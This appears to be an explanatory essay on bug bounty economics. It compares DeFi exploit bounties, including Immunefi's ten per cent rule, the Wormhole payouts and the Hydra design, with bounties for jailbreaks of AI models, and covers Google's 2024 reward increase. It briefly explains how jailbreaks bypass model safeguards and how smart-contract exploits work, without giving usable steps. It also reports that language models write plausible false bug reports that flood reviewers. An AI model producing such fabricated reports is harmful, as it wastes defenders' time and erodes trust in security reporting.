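# What Jailbreak Bounty Programmes Can Learn from How Decentralized Finance Handles Exploits

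## How the finder of a serious flaw chooses between reporting, exploiting and selling

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in a system under set rules. Netscape, maker of one of the first popular web browsers, started one in 1995, and most of the largest software companies now run them. Two younger fields have copied the idea. Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of lending, trading and similar services that run as programs on a blockchain, and its bounties reward people who report flaws that would let a thief take all of a service's funds. Developers of AI models pay for reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.

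In both fields, someone who finds a serious flaw can report it, exploit it, or sell it to someone who will exploit it. The defender offers a bounty for reporting, but is making that offer to a stranger who may have better options. Security people call a finder who reports a flaw a white hat, and one who exploits or sells it a black hat. These labels describe what the finder did. It is harder to tell whether they also describe two different kinds of people, and much of the case for bounties depends on the answer.

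### What there is to find, and how a report travels

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. A protocol is a DeFi service, made up of its smart contracts and the team or token holders who run it. *CyberChainBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents attack and repair smart contracts, reports that DeFi protocols hold tens of billions of dollars. The test draws on 541 real attacks.

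If a smart contract for lending miscounts a borrower's collateral after an unusual sequence of steps, it pays whoever triggers the error. At a bank, a thief would still have to get the money past staff and a payment system that can reverse transfers. *SEASONED* (2025), a paper on detecting such attacks, describes how they usually work. The attacker puts their own contract on the blockchain and then calls it, and that contract calls the victim contract repeatedly or distorts a price the victim contract relies on. Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts much of DeFi, adds a block of transactions about every twelve seconds, so a prepared thief can finish within minutes. *SEASONED* cites a count of 149 such attacks, with losses of $1.42 billion in 2024 alone.

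In DeFi, the finder of a flaw and the defender can also estimate, often before they communicate, the funds at risk, meaning the money an attacker could take by using that flaw. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) points out that a contract's balance is often a direct measure of what an exploit is worth, and that its compiled code is public.

A jailbreak doesn't give its finder direct access to money. Developers train a chat model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, and some add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks harmful ones. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, so its holder can keep asking. But it still provides only the model's help, and to make money the holder must use that help for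 something or find a buyer.

Bounty programmes work in much the same way whatever the flaw. The defender publishes a scope (which systems and which kinds of flaw count), a table of rewards and some rules of conduct, often with a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against finders who follow the rules. The finder sends a private report. A reviewer then triages it by reproducing the flaw, checking whether someone else reported it earlier, and grading its severity. The first finder to submit a valid report gets the reward. The flaw is made public only after the defender has fixed it or an agreed period has run out, which is known as coordinated disclosure. Many defenders hire a platform such as HackerOne or Immunefi to help run the programme. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), the defender sets the scope and rewards, while the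 platform handles intake, triage, disputes and payment and decides who may submit reports.

The finder has to disclose the flaw before learning how much they will be paid for it. Breidenbach and colleagues call this a problem of fair exchange, since the defender wants to see the flaw before paying and the finder wants to be paid before revealing it.

### The reporting inequality

Take a finder who already holds a working flaw, so that the hours spent looking for it are gone either way. Reporting is the better choice when

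qB + R ≥ sV − dF

On the left, B is the bounty, q is the chance that the defender pays it, and R is how much the finder values reputation and a clear conscience. On the right, V is what exploiting or selling the flaw would bring in, s is the share of V the finder expects to keep, d is the chance of getting caught, and F is the penalty in money terms.

In an invented example, a flaw lets its finder steal $10 million. The finder expects to keep 30 per cent, or $3 million, after laundering costs, frozen accounts and partners' cuts. The finder also faces a one-in-ten chance of a penalty they would pay $10 million to avoid, which reduces the expected value of theft by $1 million, to $2 million. The protocol offers a $1 million bounty, and the finder thinks there is a 90 per cent chance it will pay, so the bounty is worth $0.9 million. Reporting is the better choice only if R, the value the finder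 places on reporting apart from the bounty, is more than $1.1 million.

In this example, a bounty of a tenth of the funds at risk, the proportion Immunefi recommends, is not enough by itself to make reporting more profitable than theft. With no other changes, the bounty would have to be about $2.2 million. If the finder expected to keep 19 per cent of the loot instead of 30, the original $1 million would be enough with R at zero. Lowering s by one percentage point reduces the expected gain from theft by $100,000, which has the same effect as removing all doubt about payment of the bounty. A protocol that can make stolen coins hard to spend may therefore gain more from doing so than from doubling its bounty.

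The figures in the inequality are the finder's guesses, and finders differ in how much risk they will accept. Many people would take a fairly safe $900,000 over a gamble that pays more on average but could end in prison. Others have no reason to fear prison because they live where nobody will prosecute them.

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked 159 bounty hunters to rate the benefits of the work. Money ranked first, learning second, altruism eighth out of ten and reputation ninth. The low rankings of altruism and reputation don't show that R is too small to cover a gap of a million dollars, because the survey asked people who already take part why they do so, and someone who would never steal has no reason to list that as a benefit of the work. In the follow-up interviews, one hunter said of unpaid reports,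 "I just want to make companies secure." For someone like that, the inequality holds even with no bounty. The survey could not establish how many finders of ten-million-dollar flaws resemble this hunter.

The same hunters gave more useful information about q. They rated slow or missing replies as their biggest difficulty, followed by disappointing responses, which typically meant a lower severity grade, and so a lower reward, than they expected. Oyama and colleagues describe a case in which GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported leaked private keys and got no bounty because the reviewers wanted a proof that would have required carrying out an attack. When other finders hear stories like this, their q falls too, even though they had no part in the dispute.

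Smart contracts can pay bounties automatically. Breidenbach and colleagues had three versions of the same contract written independently and ran them side by side. Whenever the versions disagree on an output, the combined contract stops and pays a bounty to whoever caused the disagreement. This removes the risk that a reviewer will refuse to pay. It also makes a flaw less valuable to a thief, since a flaw in one version no longer gives access to the funds. A thief would need to find the same flaw in all three, and somebody else could claim the bounty in the meantime. They calculate that a rational finder would then report even if a full exploit was worth many times the bounty. The drawback is that users lose access to the contract whenever a disagreement halts it, and the live demonstration carried a bounty of only $3,000.

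The same choice applies to selling, but with different values of V and s. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes two markets for software flaws, offence and defence, which differ in what the buyer intends to do with the flaw. Breidenbach and colleagues put the grey-market price of the most serious flaws at as much as ten to a hundred times the bounty. The seller also leaves the riskiest part of the work to the buyer, so d may be lower.

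### Diversion and added search

A bounty can reduce attacks through diversion, which means persuading people to report flaws they would otherwise exploit or sell. It can also reduce them through added search, which means getting honest people to look harder so that they find flaws first. The inequality covers only diversion. Added search works even if the bounty persuades no one who would otherwise exploit or sell a flaw.

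A bounty can divert people who would otherwise exploit or sell flaws, or it can increase the amount of honest searching, and the two effects should produce different evidence. If it diverts people, some reports should come from those who have exploited or sold flaws before, brokers should see fewer flaws for sale or higher prices, and the extra reports should mostly concern flaws that are profitable to exploit. Attacks should fall even where the number of people searching has not grown. If it increases searching, there should be more participants, more hours spent and more reports of every grade, including more duplicates. Attacks would then fall only to the extent that honest searchers find the flaws attackers were about to use.

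A rise in reports, the figure programmes like to publish, is consistent with both explanations. So is a fall in attacks, which is much harder to establish. Oyama and colleagues calculated how many events a defender would have to observe to distinguish a change from chance. In their example, detecting a shift in valid reports took about 13 events, while detecting the accompanying shift in successful attacks took 112. Few defenders suffer that many serious attacks, and fewer survive them. Even the measured responses to higher pay, such as those to Google's 2024 increase, are mostly changes in reports.

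### The race to be first

The clearest account of added search comes from Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*. In their model a software company posts a bounty, and then n expert white hats and m black hats decide how hard to search for the same severe flaw. Only the first to find it gains anything. Programmes do not pay for second reports, and once a black hat has used a flaw the company usually notices and closes it. (Gal-Or and colleagues treat the case of several attackers quietly using one flaw as an exception and leave it out.)

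Write K for the chance that a severe flaw is there to find, W for what a black hat expects to make from it, and c_w and c_b for how costly searching is to each side. Each white hat then searches with an intensity of

K(qB + R) / ((n + m)c_w)

and each black hat with an intensity of

KW / ((n + m)c_b)

There is no B in the second expression. Attackers search exactly as hard as they did before the bounty existed. They just lose more often, and the chance that one of them is first comes to

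m/(n + m) × [1 + nK/((n + m)(n + m − 1)) × (W/c_b − (qB + R)/c_w)]

If W is the attacker's gain after allowing for the risk of punishment, as Oyama and colleagues define it, the last bracket contains the two sides of the reporting inequality, each divided by the cost of searching. Here, though, nobody compares the two sides, as white hats respond to one and black hats to the other.

In another invented example, five attackers and five white hats search for a flaw that has an even chance of existing, at a search cost of 2 each. The flaw is worth 20 to an attacker, and reputation is worth 4 to a white hat. With no bounty, attackers win the race 61 per cent of the time. A bounty of 10, half the attackers' prize, lowers that to 54 per cent, and a bounty of 16 makes the race even. The defender gets some protection, though not a great deal, without outbidding the theft and without any attacker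 changing sides.

All of this depends on both sides looking for the same flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) tested this for the Chromium and Firefox browsers and found that about 9 per cent of the flaws in released versions drew a second, independent report. That is a low rate of overlap, even among honest hunters who follow the same rules, but the count mostly stops when a flaw is fixed, on average after 70 to 80 days. Overlap increases over longer periods. Oyama and colleagues cite data from RAND, an American research institute, in which the rate rises from under 1 per cent at ninety days to about 40 per cent over fourteen years.

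Atefi and colleagues also compared the flaws outsiders reported with those attackers used. In Chromium, 71 per cent of exploited flaws were of high severity, against 45 per cent of outside reports. In Firefox, 62.5 per cent were critical, against 26 per cent. These percentages are rough because the study could identify only 37 exploited flaws in one browser and 18 in the other. The two groups clearly overlapped, since the memory errors that attackers exploited most were also among the most common in outside reports. Still, much of the extra searching that browser bounties fund probably goes to flaws no attacker was about to use. One would expect researchers and attackers to find the same flaws more often in a smart contract, which is a short public program whose funds are visible to everyone, but the browser figures cannot confirm that.

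The race model does not cover diversion, because it fixes each hacker's type before the game starts. A black hat therefore cannot take the bounty, however large. Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge this and leave switching between types to later work.

Zhou and Hui (2026), in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, assume instead that each hacker puts some value on misusing the flaw and reports it if the bounty is at least that high. This is the reporting inequality with payment certain, R set to zero and the right-hand side combined into one number. Both effects appear in their model, as "attack diversion" and "protection delegation". In one illustration, two hackers value misuse at 210,000, twenty value it at 150,000, and a varying number would gain nothing from it. The company's best bounty is 150,000, which is just enough for the twenty to report. The top two remain attackers, and when there are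 few honest searchers they may even search harder than before, because the company faces fewer attackers and has cut back its own testing. The overall chance of misuse still falls. Zhou and Hui assume that hackers will switch for money, and Gal-Or and colleagues assume that they will not, so neither paper is evidence about how many do.

Zhou and Hui point out that diverting finders from attacks is expensive because a public bounty offers everyone the same price. To win over a finder who could make 150,000 from an attack, the company must also offer 150,000 to everyone who would have reported the same flaw for much less, and the larger offer attracts more of them. The cheapest bounty for the company is often too small to divert anyone with a lucrative alternative, even when paying that person alone would cost less than the attack.

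## Immunefi's ten per cent rule and the Wormhole payment

In early 2021 DeFi services held more than $40 billion, and had lost over $200 million to hacks and scams the year before. *A DeFi Security Standard*, a proposal from Immunefi, then a new bounty platform, called for protocols to pay enough to win over people who would otherwise steal. The reward for a critical flaw would be about 10 per cent of the funds at risk. A flaw that exposed $10 million would earn up to $1 million, however little work it took to find.

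Immunefi reasoned that a flaw's value depends only on what it can do to the funds, and that every theft shows what the thief thought the flaw was worth. It recommended a bounty of only a tenth of the funds because laundering, frozen accounts and the risk of prison or revenge make stolen money worth much less than its face value. In the reporting inequality, the rule works if sV − dF is no more than R plus about a tenth of V. Immunefi did not estimate s or d. It called 10 per cent a starting figure for an experiment, and expected to raise or lower it depending on the results.

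Immunefi also advised protocols to advertise rewards as "up to" a given sum, and considered it acceptable to pay 1 per cent under a 10 per cent maximum. A finder who reads "up to $1 million" has to guess what the report will earn. Immunefi compared its rule to marine salvage, in which someone who saves a ship in danger is owed a reward that reflects the value of what they saved. However, a court or arbitrator can set a salvage award, while the protocol itself sets the bounty, at least initially.

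### From a percentage to a payment

Only reports graded critical earn a percentage. Immunefi grades smart-contract flaws by what a successful attack would do. A flaw is critical if an attacker could use it to steal users' funds, freeze them permanently or make the protocol insolvent. It is high if the attacker could freeze funds temporarily or steal interest that users have not yet claimed, and medium if the attack would do damage without earning the attacker anything. The grade can drop if the attack needs special privileges or unusual behaviour from a user.

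The finder then has to prove the flaw with working code. Immunefi's rules forbid testing on the live blockchain, but a finder can copy the contracts and their balances onto their own machine and carry out the theft there. People who find smart-contract flaws therefore rarely face the problem that cost GitGuardian its bounty.

Immunefi's bounty programme for its own contracts has more detailed terms. Immunefi counts the funds at risk at the time of the report. If an attack could be repeated but the team could pause or upgrade the contract after the first attempt, only that attempt counts. If the team could not, later attempts also count, but for 25 percentage points less for every 300 blocks of delay, about an hour on Ethereum. Counting funds at the time of the report protects the finder from a team that moves the money before assessing the claim. But it also gives the finder of a flaw in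 a growing protocol a reason to wait, because the same flaw may be worth more next month. The terms set a minimum reward of $10,000 to discourage withholding reports.

After a team confirms a critical flaw, Immunefi has an outside service check the finder's government identification before paying. People in countries under United States or United Nations sanctions cannot collect. The 2021 proposal was supposed to give even black hats a reason to report, but some of the most capable could never pass this check, so a larger bounty will not divert them. In *The bug-bounty court bringing order to DeFi*, Immunefi's founder, Mitchell Amador, told Tech.eu that North Koreans start sending deceptive messages to a crypto company's developers as soon as it announces that it has raised money.

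Immunefi has also tried to raise q, the chance that the finder gets paid. When it first listed million-dollar rewards, some researchers asked the protocols whether the offers were real. In September 2023, it introduced vaults, blockchain accounts where a protocol can deposit bounty money for everyone to see (The Block, *Immunefi launches on-chain vaults in first milestone to decentralizing bug bounty platform*, 2023). SSV, one of the first two protocols to open one, deposited $1 million, according to Immunefi. The deposit shows that the money exists, but it doesn't commit the protocol to paying. Immunefi's *Audit Comp* (2024), the rules of a contest to find flaws in its arbitration contracts, lists a known way for a protocol to empty its vault at once, even just before a finder requests arbitration.

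Arbitration was running by early 2025, and Tech.eu called it a "bug-bounty court" that December. Immunefi first tries to mediate and makes a non-binding recommendation. If that fails and the protocol has opted in, either side can go to the London Chamber of Arbitration and Mediation (LCAM). The law firm Clifford Chance, in *LCAM Launches Blockchain Expedited Arbitration Rules* (2025), counted 41 programmes that had accepted arbitration, with bounties totalling more than $43 million. An arbitrator normally decides on written submissions and must issue an award within four months of being appointed. Finders can hide their identity from the protocol, though Clifford Chance doubted that they could stay anonymous if they had to enforce an award in a national court. The firm also found the rules unclear on whether an arbitrator could take money directly from a vault.

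The fee starts at £7,500, which Immunefi says is partly meant to deter frivolous claims. For someone owed a million dollars, that is a small price for a ruling enforceable in 172 countries. But the median payment for a critical flaw is $20,000, and the fee would be about half of that. The London chamber has provided a limited number of credits to cover such costs.

### Two offers of ten million dollars

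The best-known payment on Immunefi came from Wormhole, which paid $10 million in 2022 to someone who had reported a flaw. Wormhole is a bridge that passes messages and tokens between blockchains, and operators called guardians sign each message to vouch for it. Earlier that year, in February, Wormhole had offered the same amount to a thief who had exploited a different flaw.

The theft came first, on 2 February, when an attacker exploited a mistake in how Wormhole checked signatures on Solana, one of the blockchains it connects. The attacker forged a message from the guardians and created 120,000 tokens, worth about $320 million, that were supposed to be backed one for one by ether, Ethereum's currency. The attacker exchanged 93,750 of them for ether.

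Wormhole offered the thief $10 million for the return of the funds and details of the exploit, and Fortune (2022) reported the offer the next day. Wormhole repeated it in an incident report, quoted in TechTarget's *Wormhole offers $10M to Ethereum thieves* (2022), and promised another $10 million for information leading to the thief's arrest and conviction, or to the recovery of the money. The thief ignored Wormhole's offer, according to CertiK, a firm that audits smart contracts. Jump Crypto, whose parent company owned Wormhole's developer, replaced the missing ether. About a year later, an order from the High Court of England and Wales led to the recovery of about $140 million, according to the incident log *Wormhole Hack* (2022).

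Wormhole opened its bounty programme on Immunefi on 11 February, nine days after the theft. On 24 February a finder known as satya0x reported a critical flaw in its main contract on Ethereum. Immunefi's *Wormhole Uninitialized Proxy Bugfix Review* explains the flaw. Users dealt with a proxy contract, which held the funds but passed every instruction to a second contract containing the program logic. This let the guardians upgrade Wormhole by pointing the proxy at new logic. An earlier bug fix had undone the logic contract's original setup, so the first person to run its setup function again could have named themselves guardian, approved a false upgrade and made the contract delete itself. The proxy would then have passed its instructions to an empty address. Users' funds would have been locked for good, because the code for upgrades was in the deleted contract.

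Wormhole confirmed the report and fixed the flaw the same day by running the setup function itself, and no users lost funds. The Block's *Wormhole announces $10 million bug bounty payout* (2022) reported the $10 million payment on 20 May, almost three months after the fix. Immunefi published its explanation with code that reproduces the attack. The payment was five times the previous record, a $2 million bounty from the blockchain company Polygon, according to PortSwigger's *Critical security flaw patched on the same day it was submitted*. It was also more than Google's bounty programmes paid in total in 2021.

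The contract held $736 million when the report came in, so Wormhole's $10 million bounty was about 1.4 per cent of the funds at risk. The full 10 per cent rule would have required $73.6 million. However, the flaw would have let an attacker destroy access to the money but not take any of it. As PortSwigger notes, an attacker could have made money by holding the protocol to ransom, but would have had to negotiate with a team that was able to close the flaw within a day of hearing about it. V was therefore probably far below $736 million, and $10 million may have been more than satya0x could have expected from an attack.

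The case is weak evidence of diversion. In a published statement, satya0x expressed pride in reducing a "systemic threat" and thanked both organisations. Nothing in it suggests that they considered an attack. The size of the reward may not have mattered much either. In the week after the theft, Wormhole was planning a maximum of $3.5 million, and these accounts don't establish whether satya0x knew about the higher figure when reporting. The case fits added search better. Immunefi says that satya0x found the bug by generalising from a related flaw in widely used code from OpenZeppelin, a maker of smart-contract components. Other people who knew about that flaw could have done the same, and Wormhole was fortunate that the first person to do so reported the bug.

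The thief, by contrast, already had $320 million when Wormhole offered about 3 per cent of that amount. Someone in that position has already taken the risk of committing the crime and only has to decide what to do with the proceeds. The white-hat offer in the incident report did not change the outcome, but Wormhole's bounty programme, nine days later, did give the next person to find a flaw a way to report it for a reward.

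### What a cap does

Wormhole would pay much less for the same flaw today. Its current terms, which are in Immunefi's *Wormhole* (2022) and which it last updated in November 2026, offer at most $1 million for a flaw that could drain every connected blockchain. A flaw that locks funds permanently earns at most $250,000 or 1 per cent of the value, whichever is lower. Even the full $250,000 is a fortieth of what satya0x received.

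Immunefi also caps payments in its own programme. For a critical smart-contract flaw, it pays 10 per cent of the funds affected, up to $50,000.

| Funds at risk | 10 per cent | Immunefi's own programme pays | Share of funds at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | 20% |
| $500,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 10% |
| $10 million | $1 million | $50,000 | 0.5% |
| $100 million | $10 million | $50,000 | 0.05% |

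The cap takes effect once the funds at risk pass $500,000. SSV's first deposit was $1 million, so even for a flaw that exposed only one vault of that size, the person who reported it would receive half the reward due under the ten per cent rule.

With $10 million at risk and a full 10 per cent bounty, the finder in the earlier example would report if they expected to keep no more than 19 per cent of the loot. A $50,000 cap lowers that limit to about 10 per cent. With $100 million at risk, the limit is 10 per cent without the cap and 1 per cent with it. Almost all the deterrence that remains under the cap comes from fear of punishment, so a capped bounty does very little to divert finders who have no such fear, the people for whom the rule was supposed to make the biggest difference.

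In its 2021 proposal, Immunefi responded to the objection that $100 million is too much to pay for a flaw that exposes $1 billion. It argued that a price is too high only if the buyer gets less than they pay for, and that a protocol which gives up a tenth of its funds to keep the rest has made a good purchase. If one person can find the flaw, others can too, and the funds will be gone as soon as one of them exploits it. Amador told Tech.eu that he had expected a huge wave of attacks once people realised they could steal a million dollars over the internet, and had concluded that the only answer was to pay defenders in a way that grows with the problem. Low fixed rewards don't do that, and a cap turns a proportional reward into a fixed one for the flaws that could do the most harm, so his company's $50,000 limit is hard to reconcile with his argument.

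The simplest reason for protocols to cap rewards is that many don't have a tenth of their users' deposits to spend. Immunefi suggested that they could issue new tokens, pay over time, build up a fund from fees or ask users to agree in advance to a payment from their deposits. Wormhole pays its largest rewards in its own W token, normally under a lock-up that stops the finder from selling straight away. The finder will probably value locked tokens at less than their market price.

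Wormhole also limits how much can leave a blockchain in a given period, and caps some rewards at 10 per cent of what an attacker could extract in 24 hours. This cap is consistent with the original rule, because the transfer limit reduces what a thief can take. The flat $1 million maximum has no such justification in the terms. Wormhole keeps "full discretion" over payouts, which lowers q for anyone deciding whether to trust it.

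Very large bounties could also tempt insiders. An auditor might keep quiet about a flaw and claim the bounty later through a friend, or a developer might plant a flaw deliberately. Immunefi replied that such people can already steal, so a bounty adds little temptation. That reply conflicts with the rest of its proposal, which depends on legal money being worth much more than stolen money. A developer who would never risk a theft might well consider taking $10 million that appeared legal. Caps limit this temptation. Once the reward reaches the cap, there is also no incentive to delay reporting a flaw while deposits grow.

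### Payments compared with thefts

Protocols on Immunefi paid $107.3 million for confirmed critical flaws from January 2021 to February 2026, according to the platform's *Nearly Every Long-Running Bug Bounty Program*. The median payment was $20,000 and the mean was $114,355, which implies about 940 payments. One payment of $10 million, evidently Wormhole's, made up 9 per cent of the total. HackenProof, a competing platform, seems to pay less. Its *1,100+ Valid Critical Vulnerabilities Later* reports more than 1,100 valid critical findings and a little over $26 million in bounties across all severity levels. Even if all of that money had gone to critical reports, the average would have been about $24,000.

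Immunefi compares its payments with thefts in 2024 and 2025, when the median theft was $2.2 million and the mean $24.5 million. A tenth of the median theft would be $220,000, or eleven times the median bounty. If protocols followed the 10 per cent rule, the typical critical report would concern a flaw that exposed only $200,000. Either most reported flaws threaten far less money than the flaws thieves use, or most programmes pay far less than 10 per cent, or both. The totals don't include the funds at risk for each report, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

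The thefts are also a poor guide to what bounties could have prevented. Programmes on Immunefi exclude by default any attack that needs leaked keys or passwords, yet Amador cites the Ronin bridge, where North Korean attackers stole keys by breaking into internal systems. HackenProof quotes a CertiK figure of $5.32 million for the average exploit in 2025, excluding stolen keys and operational failures. That is less than a quarter of Immunefi's mean. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that many of the largest thefts did not depend on the sort of flaw that smart-contract bounties cover.

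The five largest thefts accounted for 62 per cent of everything stolen in 2024 and 2025. The median theft was below the $4.5 million of the previous three years, a fall Immunefi attributes partly to better security, including bounties. But the number of thefts has stayed at around 95 a year. The share of active programmes that receive a critical report in a given year has also barely changed, at about half, because developers keep adding code with new flaws.

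Immunefi collects a fee on bounties and uses these figures to sell them. It argues that paying $20,000 is an easy choice when the alternative is a $25 million theft. That would be right if each payment prevented a theft of average size, but thieves would never have found some of the reported flaws, and others would have exposed little money. Immunefi also reports that 93.9 per cent of programmes at least five years old have received a valid critical report. Flaws are therefore common even in code that many people have examined, which is a good reason to keep looking for them. But without a comparison to protocols that have no bounties, the figure doesn't show that bounties reduce thefts. It also excludes protocols that were robbed and shut down in their first year.

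### Bounty hunters and fixed-fee auditors

The October 2025 version of *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2023) matches nearly 10,000 audit reports and bounty programmes to thousands of DeFi protocols launched between 2020 and 2025, along with more than 300 security breaches. Auditing firms charge a fixed fee to review code over a few weeks, usually before launch. Bounty hunters earn money only for what they find, and mostly work on live protocols.

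In the raw data, audited protocols were more likely to be breached than unaudited ones, probably because teams with complicated or risky designs are more inclined to hire an auditor. To correct for this, Landsman and colleagues compared audited protocols with similar unaudited ones. They also used an FBI warning about DeFi thefts, which increased demand for audits for reasons unrelated to the quality of any one protocol's code. After these corrections, bounty programmes and audits by the leading firms were reliably linked to fewer breaches, but having an audit of any kind was not. In the months after a protocol opened a bounty programme, breaches were less frequent and less costly.

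This is the best independent evidence that bounties help, but the timing of bounties may explain part of the result. Nearly 80 per cent of breaches happen within six months of launch, so a protocol that opens a bounty later has already passed its most dangerous period and would probably have been safer from then on anyway. Many protocols, like Wormhole, open one only after a theft, when they are also repairing their code and may have lost many of their deposits. The share of protocols with a bounty programme rises by 15 to 20 percentage points in the six months after a breach, from about 10 per cent. Landsman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot entirely rule out such effects. Their result also concerns only whether a protocol has a bounty programme, so it does not support a 10 per cent reward over a lower one.

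### When a smaller bounty is enough

Immunefi's rule depends on thieves running some risk of being caught or losing part of what they steal. Breidenbach and colleagues instead suppose that a thief keeps everything and never gets caught. In that case, someone with a complete exploit will report it only if the bounty is larger than the contract's whole balance, which no protocol can pay. Their three-version contract, Hydra, is meant to give people a reason to report earlier, when they have found a flaw in one version but not yet in the other two.

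That finder can claim the bounty now or keep searching and hope that nobody else claims it first. Write gap for how many times more likely a random faulty input is to break at least one version than to break all of them in the same way, and α for how fast honest searchers work compared with the attacker. The chance of completing the theft before an honest searcher stops the contract is 1/(1 + α × gap). Claiming the bounty is then the better choice if

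bounty > balance / (1 + α × gap)

If the attacker works as fast as all the honest searchers together, α is 1, and a bounty of 10 per cent is enough when the gap is above 9. To estimate a realistic gap, Breidenbach and colleagues used an old NASA experiment in which several programmers had independently written the same software. With three versions, all three were at least 75 times less likely to fail together than a single version was to fail, and on average the gap was about 4,400. For a contract holding $10 million, a gap of 75 requires a bounty of about $132,000, and a gap of 4,400 requires about $2,300.

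Automatic payment creates a new problem, because pending transactions on a blockchain are public. A finder could hold back a flaw, watch for someone else's claim and pay a higher fee to have their own processed first. Finders would then lose nothing by waiting, and the design would lose its advantage. Breidenbach and colleagues solved this by letting finders hide a claim inside what looks like an ordinary payment to a new address, with a small deposit, and reveal it later. A finder who is holding back a flaw can no longer see when a rival makes a claim, and has to keep paying deposits to stay ahead. For a $100,000 bounty and a week of competition, a deposit of $278 makes the tactic unprofitable.

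The protocol has to write and maintain every version, and running them all makes each transaction more expensive. Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues report in *The Hydra Framework for Principled, Automated Bug Bounties* that they found several bugs in each version of their own test contracts, but none that affected all three. But their software could handle only 76 per cent of the contracts in use on Ethereum at the time. They also reviewed nine earlier smart-contract failures and judged that the design would have helped only partly, if at all, with the two most expensive. The larger of these, which affected $300 million, involved a flaw that let outsiders make a contract delete itself, much like the one satya0x later found in Wormhole.

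## Google's 2024 reward increase and the rise of AI-written reports

The DeFi evidence does not show whether a larger bounty works better than a smaller one. To find out, someone has to change the reward and count the reports. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, after about a decade with little change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) measured the results using the company's own records. All six authors worked at Google.

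Google sorts its systems into tiers according to how much harm a flaw in them could do. The top reward roughly tripled for Tier 0, where a flaw could have global impact, and stayed the same for Tier 3. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, a period in which 487 people reported 957 distinct, confirmed flaws. They also followed two other Google programmes whose rewards had not changed. They ended the comparison at the end of 2024 because rival companies raised their own rewards in 2025 and AI tools for finding bugs became popular.

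### What the extra money bought

The monthly count of confirmed flaws of all kinds rose by about 13, or 37 per cent, with no significant change in the two comparison programmes. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the count jumped in July or began to climb faster, and could not rule out chance. The increase in Tier 0 reports was much clearer, from one every three months to more than three a month.

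Elasticity is the percentage change in reports for each 1 per cent change in pay. Tier 0 reports rose by 900 per cent while the average payment for one rose by 124 per cent, so the elasticity was

900 ÷ 124 ≈ 7.2

For all flaws together, the elasticity was only about 0.2, so doubling the pay would bring roughly 20 per cent more reports. Oyama and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, from more than 3,800 months of data on HackerOne programmes, that also found a weak response. An average like this can hide a strong response for the most serious flaws, because minor flaws make up most of the reports.

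The estimate of 7.2 is imprecise because it rests on about six Tier 0 flaws before the increase and twenty after it. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32, but even the bottom of that range is ten times the elasticity for all flaws.

Reviewers grade the severity of an attack separately from the tier, which describes the system under attack. For flaws graded high or critical, the elasticity was only about a quarter, and their share of all reports rose by an amount that could easily be chance. Google had raised its rewards by tier, and finders seem to have moved to the systems where it now paid more. Some of the Tier 0 increase could also be relabelling, since Google redrew the columns of its reward table in the same month, but that would not explain why reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good also increased, with an elasticity above 1.

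Google got these flaws cheaply. Its monthly spending on Tier 0 reports rose from about $2,500 to about $55,000, or less than $18,000 for each additional flaw, not counting the higher payments for everything else. The supply may not last, however. Tier 0 reports tapered off in late 2025, and Wang and colleagues suggest that finders had already reported the easier flaws.

### Existing researchers and newcomers

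Researchers who had reported to Google before the increase found fewer flaws in total afterwards, but they accounted for much of the rise in high-value ones. Newcomers supplied the growth in the overall count. Their numbers did not noticeably rise, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues think that most participants come across flaws incidentally and will report them for any reasonable sum, while a minority hunt for a living and go where the pay is best. Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes. If so, those companies lost some of what Google gained, and honest searching grew less overall than it did at Google.

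This is good evidence that the higher reward led hunters to search more. Experienced hunters could apparently have found more Tier 0 flaws before the increase, but did so only once the reward justified the time.

The Tier 0 increase fits the pattern expected from diversion, but it is not evidence of diversion, because Google raised its rewards most for the flaws that are most profitable to exploit. Honest hunters responding to pay would have produced the same pattern. Wang and colleagues had no data on attacks and could not check whether prices had changed on the black market or at exploit brokers, companies that buy flaws to resell them. They note that brokers pay far more than bounty programmes but want a narrower range of flaws. They also couldn't tell how many of the extra flaws Google's own engineers would have found anyway.

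### The cost of reading reports

A bounty also rewards people for sending in guesses, and guessing now takes very little effort. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that a language model can write a plausible but false report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to reject it. Oyama and colleagues cite a 334 per cent increase in the queue at Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, over three weeks. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Its maintainer had already acknowledged that even lowering the reward would put off some highly skilled researchers.

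Other programmes kept their bounties and made reporting harder. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until they have earned a payment. Cantina, another platform for smart-contract bounties, takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. The Node.js software project stopped accepting reports from people with no track record on HackerOne.

GitHub, the code-hosting site, changed its rules and rewards. In *Raising the bar* (May 2026), the company welcomed the use of AI but required a working demonstration of every flaw. It also replaced cash with branded merchandise for reports that led to a fix but showed no significant security risk. Two months later, GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) announced a permanent invitation-only programme with its own pay scale. The new rewards apply to reports made from 27 July.

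| Severity | Public programme | VIP programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

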